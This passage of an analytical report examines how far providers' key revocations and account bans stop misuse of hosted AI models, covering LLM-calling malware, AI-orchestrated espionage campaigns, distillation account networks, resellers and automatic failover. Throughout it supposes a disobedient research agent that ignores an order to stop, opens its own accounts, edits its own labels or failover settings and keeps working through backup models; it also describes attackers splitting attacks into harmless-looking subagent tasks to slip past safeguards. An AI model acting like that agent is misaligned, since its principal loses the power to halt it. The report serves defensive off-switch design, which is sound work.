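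| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Hugging Face, which served a Qwen model | Google, June 2025 | Google mentions nothing |
| SesameOp | OpenAI's Assistants API | Microsoft, July 2025 | One API key and its account; no date given |

Without the dates, nobody outside these companies can work out the decision or enforcement delay for any of the three.

### What each program could do without its key

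PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that puts other software on a computer. It uses a built-in API key to request new code from Gemini that antivirus software won't recognise, and one version was meant to rewrite itself completely every hour. Each rewritten copy would have carried the same key, so revoking it would have stopped every copy from rewriting itself again. But the copies could still try to spread to removable and network drives, because that part of the program doesn't use Gemini.

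Google's action probably prevented little harm. The malware's author had left the self-rewriting function switched off, and Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. The group doesn't define "assets", but it says elsewhere that it disables attackers' projects and accounts.

PROMPTSTEAL reached real victims when APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Google called this its first sighting of malware querying a language model in a live operation. According to Li and Moutos in *What Is LameHug?*, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered the program on 10 July 2025 and calls it LAMEHUG. The program poses as an image generator. In the background, it requests commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to gather details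 about the computer and copy the user's documents. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running such models, serves the replies. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them and sends what it collects to the attackers' server.

Revoking the program's access would protect computers that it had not yet searched. Revocation would help a computer already infected only if it came very early, because the program needs only a couple of replies to do its work, and the stolen files then travel by a route that Hugging Face doesn't control. APT28 could also do without the model. Malware of this type usually carries its commands in its own code, and the group could release a new version that does the same. Google saw new versions with better disguises and a different way of communicating with the operators, so the group was still working on the program.

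SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. Microsoft's incident responders found it while investigating a break-in that had already lasted several months. The intruders controlled it through OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants on OpenAI's models and stored the assistants' settings and messages. They left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account's storage, and the backdoor collected them, ran them and posted the results back.

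Microsoft and OpenAI investigated together and found that the account had called no model. Disabling the key therefore cut a message channel, and the backdoor stayed on the infected computers, where it could still run but could no longer receive orders through that account. The intruders had also installed web shells, small programs that run an intruder's commands, on machines inside the network. SesameOp was one of several files Microsoft found that could connect those web shells to the outside, so closing the OpenAI account may not have shut the intruders out. OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, which would have broken this version of SesameOp even without an investigation.

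A filter that checks prompts and replies for dangerous content would not have caught SesameOp, because the commands were encrypted and never reached a model. Microsoft found the malware on the victim's computers and then told OpenAI which activity to look for. The consultancy with the disobedient research agent would likewise have to alert its provider.

### The argument that a built-in key is a weakness

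Most commercial models require an API key, and these keys have recognisable formats. A program that carries one can therefore be easy to identify, even if the model writes different malicious code each time the program runs. Anyone who examines the file can also see the instructions it sends to the model. In *LABScon25 Replay*, a summary of their talk for SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call this dependence on keys and instructions a "fundamental flaw" in much of the malware that uses language models.

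Their team searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that most of these were harmless programs whose developers had carelessly left a key inside. A key alone is therefore weak evidence of malice. The team found previously unknown malware by also searching for built-in instructions and using a language model to judge their purpose.

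One of the finds, MalTerminal, may be the earliest malware of this type. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it against a victim. It relied on an OpenAI interface that the company has since retired, so it would fail today even with a valid key. PROMPTFLUX's author guarded against part of this problem by having it request the latest stable version of its Gemini model.

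SentinelLABS also claims that such malware is fragile because it stops working properly when the provider revokes the key. The best numbers on this come from *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), a study for the security company Intezer. Fishbein extracted 647 keys from files on VirusTotal and tested only whether providers still accepted them. About 99.5% no longer worked. The three that did were all Gemini keys from Android apps, and Fishbein reported them to Google.

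Fishbein infers that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke the ones they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, so some keys may have expired or their owners may have replaced them. Nearly all the files were ordinary apps, so the result mostly concerns developers' mistakes. Testing whether a key still works also doesn't show whether it worked for ten minutes or three weeks before it was revoked.

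I find the claim about detection more convincing than the claim about fragility, but detection also depends on somebody obtaining a copy of the program. Spies who infect a few carefully chosen computers may keep their malware off VirusTotal for a long time.

### Several keys, free accounts and local models

A program can carry spare keys. Suppose each key has a 99.5% chance of being dead by the time an attacker tries it, as in Fishbein's collection. The chance that at least one of n keys still works is:

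1 − 0.995ⁿ

With one key the chance is 0.5%, and with twenty it is about 10%. But the formula assumes that keys stop working independently, and keys in the same file don't, because anyone who finds the file gets all of them. Spare keys help when a provider notices odd use on one account, but they help much less when a researcher reads the file and reports every key in it, unless the keys belong to several providers and one of them is slow to act.

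PROMPTSPY, an Android program, avoids this problem because its operators can send a new Gemini key to copies already installed on phones, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Revoking the first key therefore interrupts the program's use of Gemini only until the operators send another. ESET (2026), the security company that discovered PROMPTSPY, announced it in February and thinks it was aimed mainly at users in Argentina. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY but again gave no date.

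Most of PROMPTSPY would keep working even if it permanently lost access to Gemini. It uses Gemini to work out which parts of the screen to touch so that the phone keeps the app open. Its main function, which lets the operators watch and control the phone, needs no AI. Google later found that its developers had designed the Gemini part to take on other tasks as well, so the dependence could grow. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's phone and thought it might be only a demonstration. A victim can remove it by restarting the phone in safe mode, which stops it more completely than any action Google can take against the API key.

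Free access weakens the argument further. Hugging Face requires a token, its equivalent of an API key, but a free account needs no payment method and allows a few hundred requests an hour, according to Fishbein. If the limit is 300 requests an hour and each infected computer needs two requests, one free token could serve 150 computers an hour.

Researchers disagree about where PROMPTSTEAL's tokens came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks APT28 probably stole them. Fishbein, who knows of no token built into the program, treats PROMPTSTEAL as an example of free access. The source affects how hard it would be for the attackers to recover from a revocation, since they need another victim to replace a stolen token but may need only another email address to replace a free one.

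A few services accept requests without a key, so the provider has no key to revoke. It can still limit or block requests by IP address, but malware on hundreds of computers sends requests from hundreds of addresses, each of which is allowed a small number of requests.

Malware can also use a model without going through a provider. Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype that runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on the infected computer. OpenAI never receives the requests, so it can't refuse them. But the attack only works if the victim's computer is powerful enough to run the model.

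QUIETVAULT, which Google has seen in real operations, steals developers' login tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. If those tools call a hosted model, the requests come from the victim's account, as they do with a stolen key. If the provider cut off that account, the attackers would still have the login tokens they had already stolen.

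The fragility that SentinelLABS describes therefore applies only to programs with a fixed set of keys and no way to get more. That design is worth copying for the consultancy's research agent. If the agent has one key, can't obtain another, and works behind a firewall that blocks every other model service, revoking the key will end its use of outside models.

### After the takedowns

In September 2025, three months after discovering PROMPTFLUX, Google observed HONESTCUE, malware that asks Gemini to write code that downloads and runs other malware. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), HONESTCUE's requests would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know what the code was for. The group suspects that the malware came from a single developer or a small team still testing the technique.

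There seems to be no public follow-up on whether the people behind PROMPTFLUX or PROMPTSPY came back with new accounts. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing move among attackers from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. These frameworks are much closer to a recruiting agent than PROMPTFLUX was. But growth in attackers' overall use of AI doesn't show whether a particular takedown worked, since Google may have stopped one program for good while other people wrote new ones.

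Malware that calls a model while it runs may still be rare on victims' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a hosted model while running. Some were ransomware probably written with AI help, and others merely used an AI product's name as bait. But the data from customers' machines end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, so they are a poor guide to how common such malware is now.

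The main technical point of Unit 42's report is sound, though the report is partly an advertisement for security software sold by Unit 42's parent company. A program that locks files or steals passwords has to do so on the victim's computer, where security software can recognise the behaviour and block it. This works whether the instructions came from Gemini, a free account or a model on the same machine, and the provider doesn't need to know that anything is wrong.

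## Account bans in the published threat reports

A provider can cut off malware that carries one built-in key by disabling that key. A group of people can spread an operation over dozens of accounts, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can shut the group out. Anthropic and OpenAI describe some takedowns of such groups in public threat reports. Several of the groups used Claude much as a recruiting agent would, with one program dividing up the work and sending the pieces to other copies of the model.

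### From a first signal to a ban

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators.

Providers also find accounts through outside tips. A tip from the All Eyes on Wagner research project led Anthropic to an account that wrote material for a pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic. Another, from OpenAI, led it to someone in Kenya who was mass-producing political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Tips help because a provider sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic can see someone write fake posts, but it has to rely on others to learn where they were posted.

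Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people use, which is hard when each account does little. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. At the peak they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about one every 100 seconds per account, which is an ordinary rate for an automated program.

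Shared habits can reveal that one operator runs several accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Such a fixed pattern is easy to search for, and Anthropic has since built detection rules based on the operation's habits.

A provider can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who is behind it. Identifying those people, called attribution, can take longer, although they sometimes reveal who they are. Iranian propagandists used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but then named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

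On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it may warn users, or suspend or end their access, if they break its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on supported regions. On its help page for banned users, Anthropic says it can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. Neither page lists an agent's disobedience to its principal as a reason for any of these measures. The consultancy from the earlier examples would probably have to show that its research agent had also broken one of Anthropic's rules, for instance by opening an account under a false name.

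For API customers, Anthropic's warnings depend on how much rule-breaking it sees across the entire account. If the research agent misbehaved often enough, the warning would apply to the whole account, which the consultancy's other programs also use. In 2025 OpenAI added an API field that lets developers send a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the developer. The consultancy could label each of its agents in the same way, but the calling program fills in the field, so an agent that can edit its own program can also change its label.

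After a ban, the provider turns what it learned into new detection rules. It also shares indicators, such as internet addresses and domain names, with other companies and the authorities, and it may notify the victims. Sharing is the only step that can affect recruited models at other providers, and each of those providers must decide for itself whether to act.

### Ten days in September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

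The group had built a framework that ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework used Claude to split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to other instances of Claude, called subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

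Anthropic started investigating immediately and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days, rather than all at the end. Some accounts may have lost access within hours and others much later, so the decision and enforcement delays together lasted up to about ten days, depending on the account. The detection delay is unknown because Anthropic doesn't say when the group first used Claude. It says only that the deception worked for long enough to launch the campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

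Ten days is a long time in an attack of this kind. In an example that Anthropic gives, Claude needed two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy what was there and sort it by its value to a spy. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If an account survived for the full ten days, or 240 hours, the number of such jobs it had time for, one after another, was between:

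240 ÷ 6 = 40 and 240 ÷ 2 = 120

The real number was probably far lower, since few of the break-ins succeeded. But the sum shows why it made sense for Anthropic to ban accounts as it found them, even at the risk of alerting the group, rather than wait until it understood the whole operation.

The bans cut GTG-1002 off from Claude, which Anthropic estimates did 80 to 90% of the group's tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also did much of the planning, so losing it hurt the group more than it would hurt the consultancy's research agent, which could keep planning with its own open-weight model without any hosted account.

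Much of the group's work survived the ban. The framework tracked each attack's progress across sessions. Claude had also kept files on the services it found, the credentials it collected and the methods that worked, which let a different operator resume after an interruption. The group seems to have handed lasting access to some victims' networks to other teams. Anthropic had no control over that access, so those victims had to find and remove the intruders themselves, and Anthropic's notification was more useful to them than the ban.

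### Work that outlasts the account

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says the operation's activity fits public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

The operators used AI agents to keep their malware hidden. The agents checked whether any security product detected it. If one did, they rewrote the part that had triggered the detection, rebuilt the program and checked again until no product detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers for victims' devices to download. A new antivirus detection normally forces attackers to redo weeks of work, but these operators could leave that work to the agents.

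If Anthropic cuts off the accounts, the loop stops at the code-rewriting step, at least until the operators connect another model. But the copies already on victims' computers keep running. Some of the group's malware was designed to block security updates on the machines it infected, so the last version built with Claude could stay hidden there long after antivirus companies had learned to recognise it.

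The operators also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involved. Anthropic doesn't say whether these jobs called Claude. Renewing a token takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so the jobs could well have kept running after a ban. The operators had registered their own devices in victims' cloud systems, and only the victims or their cloud providers could remove them. Anthropic counts GTG-20006 among the operations it disrupted, but doesn't say when the misuse began or when access ended.

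GTG-10007 most closely resembles the recruiting agent in this report's examples. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, probably worked from Changsha and targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent split jobs among many subagents, which worked in parallel. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public military and government material while the operators were away. Others searched the software of network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible new ones in one month.

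Between sessions, the operation saved its memory of the campaign, including lists of targets, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions. A new session loaded all this and continued where the last one had stopped.

Anthropic banned the operators' accounts and added monitoring for related activity. If every agent ran on Claude through those accounts, the bans stopped the lead agent, the subagents and the scheduled collectors together. The operators may still have the saved memory, though Anthropic doesn't say where they kept it. If it was on their own machines, they could give it to another company's model, as the research agent could with its transcript. The operators also kept their finished exploits, the programs that attack a particular flaw, which run without a model.

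The saved memory therefore matters more to the design of an off switch than the number of subagents. One ban can stop a thousand subagents that share an account, but a new model needs only a few pages of notes and a list of passwords to take over the work. To make its own switch work better than Anthropic's did here, the consultancy could keep the research agent's notes in storage that it controls, and lock that storage when it revokes the key.

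Bans can also come too late to stop what an agent has already scheduled elsewhere. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh had a second script that queued YouTube videos a month or more ahead through a separate automation service. Closing all 29 Claude accounts would not remove the videos already in that queue.

A ban works best before an operation has produced much that can survive it. In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently a commercial intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, against real people. A ban can also come before an influence operation has many readers. A French advertising agency used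 Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but most of the articles that Anthropic examined had attracted few readers by the time of the ban.

### Two takedowns at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Cambodia, whose users posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling sites and police officers. The lead in the case came from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, write advertisements and make pictures of forged passports and legal notices.

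The scammers met their targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. WhatsApp could probably notice the fraud more easily than OpenAI, because victims can report a contact there, while OpenAI cannot tell from a translated love letter whether the sender is sincere. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared indicators with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

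The bans stopped the network from using the model for translation and forgery. They didn't remove the fake profiles or end the conversations already under way with what may have been hundreds of people. They also couldn't help some of the users. A few had written about debts, detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI thinks that people in the network may have been trafficked and forced to work there. A ban applies to whoever is using the account, who isn't always the one in charge, and the same would be true if the user were an agent following someone else's orders.

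The other case involves political posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. One group of users posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so both groups connected through VPNs.

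OpenAI thinks a private technology company with provincial government clients ran the data-centre accounts. It banned the tariff accounts although it could not establish who employed the people behind them. Account bans have this advantage over court orders and criminal charges, which usually require identifying the culprit first.

The case also shows that OpenAI's bans can't stop activity that doesn't rely on its models. OpenAI found more accounts on X that spread a false story about stolen ChatGPT data. It tied them to the tariff campaign because they amplified the campaign's posts and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. But none of them seemed to have published text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had nothing to ban. X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post, independently of OpenAI's investigation.

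OpenAI dates the Cambodian takedown only to "earlier this year" and gives no dates for the bans on the Chinese accounts, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long either group used ChatGPT before losing access.

### Which bans get into the reports

Most of the published cases have this gap. Providers keep records of requests and could often work out the total delay, but they rarely publish it. The median delay across all the accounts they investigate would be enough and would reveal little about their methods.

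The reports also favour notable cases, and even the study by Guru and colleagues covers only a small fraction of the bans. It examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the study covers fewer than six in every 10,000 of the bans from its study period.

Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques. This selection suits a study of techniques, but it makes the sample a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic bans accounts. An account that Anthropic closes after two requests leaves almost nothing to classify, so quick bans are likely to be missing from the study.

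The study is more useful for understanding whom a provider notices. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so most of these attackers already had an agent at work. The variety of their techniques did not set the most dangerous attackers apart. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the highest possible risk score, 100, but several low-risk users tried more techniques. Skill was no better as a guide. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 stood out because of the software around the model, which linked the steps of an attack and let Claude carry them out with little human help.

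The risk score combines three components:

risk = threat posed by the user + contribution of the model + actual or possible impact

Security analysts traditionally multiply such components, because an attack with no chance of causing harm is no risk. Guru and colleagues add them to keep the score high enough to attract attention early, which should shorten the detection delay. If a user builds working malware and no victim is known, multiplying by an impact of zero gives a risk of zero, and the provider would have no reason to look closer until somebody got hurt. Even with addition, a research agent that merely ignored an order to stop would get a low score, because it would score close to zero on all three components.

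Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block some requests as they arrive, such as those to write ransomware or steal data in bulk. Where these work, banning an account quickly matters less, because the harmful requests get no useful answer before the ban. GTG-1002's subagents would be hard for these safeguards to catch, because their separate tasks looked harmless.

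### Appeals, and bans that were mistakes

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The January 2026 figures cover the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and the July update covers the first half of 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
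| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturned bans per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The later figure for bans is about 63,000 a day. No team of investigators could examine that many accounts, so software must make nearly all of these decisions, and the patient investigations described in the threat reports are exceptions.

Dividing 42,000 by 11.4 million suggests that fewer than 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. But that calculation counts only the mistakes that someone appealed against and Anthropic then admitted. Let W be the number of wrongful bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans, the number it overturns is:

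R = W × a × s

Anthropic reports that 42,000 bans were overturned on appeal, but nobody knows what share of wrongly banned users appealed or what share of those appeals succeeded. The published figures are therefore consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, there would be 42,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 105,000 wrongful bans, or about 0.9% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and half of them won, there would be 1.68 million, or about 15%.

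Anthropic may restore some accounts out of leniency, which makes R too high. An appeal filed in June may succeed in July, and Anthropic has warned that its replies are taking longer than usual. The total number of bans is also misleading for a business customer, because it may include huge numbers of throwaway accounts whose owners never appeal. These would make the average error rate look low even if Anthropic often banned real companies by mistake.

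The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or it may have become better at admitting them. A fresh review of a random sample of bans, by people who had no part in the original decisions, would give a much better estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken than appeals can.

In April 2026 a mistaken suspension affected an entire company. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. According to NDTV, the company received an email about a breach of the terms of use that didn't identify the rule. It had to appeal through a Google form. Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that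 the staff had lost their conversation histories, saved skills and Claude's connections to their other software.

Belo regained access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware, and the only explanation given was that the ban had been a false positive. Molina credited the public complaint. That may be right, although Anthropic could have reversed the ban anyway. A company with fewer followers might have waited longer.

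OpenAI has also suspended some users' accounts by mistake, in its case because of an unspecified fault, and after restoring them it still had to sort out their subscriptions and credits. A provider can reactivate an account quickly, but it may not be able to restore everything that depended on it. For example, an agent that lost its model partway through a job may have moved only some of the files or given a customer an incomplete answer.

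Only someone who has logged in to the banned account can use Anthropic's appeal form. This works for Belo, but not for a principal, such as the consultancy, whose agent has opened its own account. If Anthropic banned that account, only the agent could appeal.

A customer can try to protect its staff's accounts from a ban on its agents by putting the agents in a separate organisation at the provider. But an investigator who finds that both organisations use the same payment card and office address may conclude that they belong together and ban both.

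## Replacement accounts and automatic switching between providers

A ban ends a customer's access only if the customer has no other account and no other model to use. Some AI companies have used thousands of accounts under false names to copy Claude, and ordinary software now automatically sends failed requests to another provider's model. Both practices weaken a provider's off switch, though using false accounts is fraud and switching models during an outage is good engineering.

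### More than 20,000 accounts at once

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there buy it from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed requests used to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says such networks have "no single points of failure". They use cloud companies' services as well as Anthropic's own API, so several companies may have to act to shut one out.

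Banning one account in a network of 20,000 probably removes none of the network's capacity, because the other accounts can take over the work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six per account per day. If Anthropic had banned nine-tenths of those accounts, the remaining 538 could have sent all the requests at about 56 a day each, which one busy programmer might send.

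The network also replaces the accounts it loses. If it opens *a* accounts a day, and each lasts *L* days on average before a ban, the number open at any time settles at:

N = a × L

If accounts last 30 days on average (an invented figure), a network must open about 667 a day to keep 20,000 open. If Anthropic cut the average life to three days, the network would shrink to 2,000 accounts unless it opened ten times as many each day. A provider can shrink the network by finding and closing accounts sooner or by making them harder to open.

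The largest known campaign came later in 2026. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million. The operators had two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, more than most takedowns remove at once, but the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second.

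A much smaller operation can also recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the developer of a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's partners took down the relay networks the platform used. The developer returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partner companies with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store the requests.

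### The countermeasures

Anthropic links accounts by their behaviour. It connected DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Moonshot's were harder to connect because they were of several types. Another sign of copying is hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, such as a request for expert data analysis.

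By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious reseller accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This makes it harder for the organisation to move its work to accounts Anthropic has missed, but the copying continues during the investigation. The delay is easier to accept here than in a hacking campaign like GTG-1002's, where each extra day could bring another break-in.

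Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would require some new users to show a government ID and take a live selfie, according to Okta. Anthropic can now also demand a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But criminals have gotten past such checks elsewhere. GTG-50020, the group that attacked about thirty AI companies, opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces by automating the identity checks. Checks at sign-up also don't prevent the use of keys stolen from real customers.

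Providers can also make answers less useful for training. Claude, for example, now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards work. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after safeguards spoiled its results. But Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

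Sharing information with other companies helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the campaigns it disclosed in February, because partners had seen the same people on their own services. It is less clear whether sharing also leads to faster bans.

In April 2026 a Chinese studio, GTG-15001, was using models from several companies to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. A different company's model suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other companies what it had found, but doesn't say how they responded.

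Okta reported a reseller called Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which protects websites and hides their servers' addresses. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site, but by 16 July it had declined to act on a second address the reseller used.

The campaigns for which Anthropic gave figures in September add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. These totals don't show whether the countermeasures work. Copying may have grown despite the bans, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it, and the two totals cover different periods. A count of one network's daily exchanges before and after a mass ban would be much better evidence, and Anthropic could probably produce one.

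### When the caller doesn't know which model answers

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, which Anthropic doesn't name. It also gave customers software that stole their real Anthropic logins, and sold those logins to other resellers.

Suppose the consultancy's research agent had bought access from this group. If the consultancy asked Anthropic to cut the agent off, Anthropic would find none of the agent's requests. The company serving the hidden model could block them, but nobody would know to ask that company. Anthropic might instead see heavy use of the consultancy's real account by whoever had bought the stolen login, and mistake this for the agent's activity.

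Moonshot sells its own model, Kimi, but secretly sent some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who were using certain coding tools. When Anthropic banned Moonshot's accounts, Moonshot's affected customers might have lost some answers, but more likely they noticed nothing, because Moonshot could have gone back to answering with Kimi.

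Even a reseller that supplies the real model can hide which company is able to cut off access. Poison Claude, which Okta found had 881 users, told customers that it pooled accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives for Bedrock, and sent each request through one of them. Amazon is the company that has to refuse requests sent through the Bedrock accounts. The consultancy can't see which account carried a request, so its own best option is to block the reseller's address on its network.

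### What software does when a request fails

The research agent could also switch models without fraud through failover, which is automatic switching to another key, model or provider when a request fails. Failover is meant to keep a product working when one provider has an outage or runs short of capacity. It also reduces the damage when a provider bans a customer by mistake, as happened to Belo, an Argentine company that lost access for 15 hours.

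OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier, switches in two stages. By default, if one company serving a model fails, OpenRouter tries another that serves the same model. A customer can also list other models to try next. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger a move to the next model, including a rate limit or a refusal by a content filter. In practice, some errors don't, such as the error for a badly formed request, which OpenRouter returns straight to the caller. If the last model on the list also fails, the caller gets that model's error.

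LiteLLM is software that a company can run as its own gateway to many providers. If a request still fails after a set number of retries, LiteLLM sends it to the next model on the customer's list, according to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*. Separate lists cover prompts that are too long and content that a provider refuses, and the general list covers every other error. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, first tries any other keys it has for the same provider and then other models, as OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains.

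| Program | Provider is down | Provider refuses the key | Provider refuses the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tries other providers of the same model, then the next listed model | By default, replaces a customer's failed provider key with its own capacity | Tries the next listed model |
| LiteLLM | Retries, then tries the next listed model | Tries the next listed model | Uses a separate list, if the customer has made one |
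| OpenClaw | Retries up to eight times, then tries other keys, then the next listed model | Tries other keys, then the next listed model | Usually ends the turn |

These programs mostly treat a ban like any other failure and work around it. A ban can even trigger a faster switch than an outage. OpenClaw retries the same model during an outage because the fault may pass, but moves on at once when a provider refuses a key. Similarly, LiteLLM's *Error Reference* recommends retrying after an outage but not after a rejected key.

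It makes sense for the programs not to treat a refused key as an order to stop, because the key may have expired, or someone may have replaced it and forgotten to update the program. Providers also sometimes send errors that look like a revoked key when the real problem is an outage. For this reason, OpenClaw initially sets a revoked key aside for only ten minutes, as it does with an account that has run out of credit, and can then try the key again.

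If the consultancy revokes the research agent's Claude key and the agent's program lists GPT-6 Astra as the backup, the next summary comes from OpenAI. The conversation carries over, but LiteLLM has to drop Claude's encrypted reasoning because another provider can't read it. The new model therefore has to work through the problem again.

The switch is also easy to miss. When a backup model handles a request, LiteLLM returns a normal success code. It records the switch in the response's headers and in a spending log, along with the model originally requested. An employee who knows to look there can see that the agent is still working.

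The consultancy can turn failover off. OpenClaw doesn't switch models if the list of backups is empty or if the user has chosen a particular model for the session, and cancelling a task stops the whole chain. But these settings are part of the agent's own program, so they are a poor safeguard against an agent that can edit it.

A gateway that the consultancy controls is safer. The consultancy can keep the provider keys there and give the agent only a key to the gateway. If it then revokes the agent's key, LiteLLM rejects the agent's requests before they reach any provider, so it never switches them to another one. This works only if the agent has no other key and no other way out of the network. A gateway failure can also cut off every model at once. In August 2025, a database fault took OpenRouter's gateway down for about 50 minutes.

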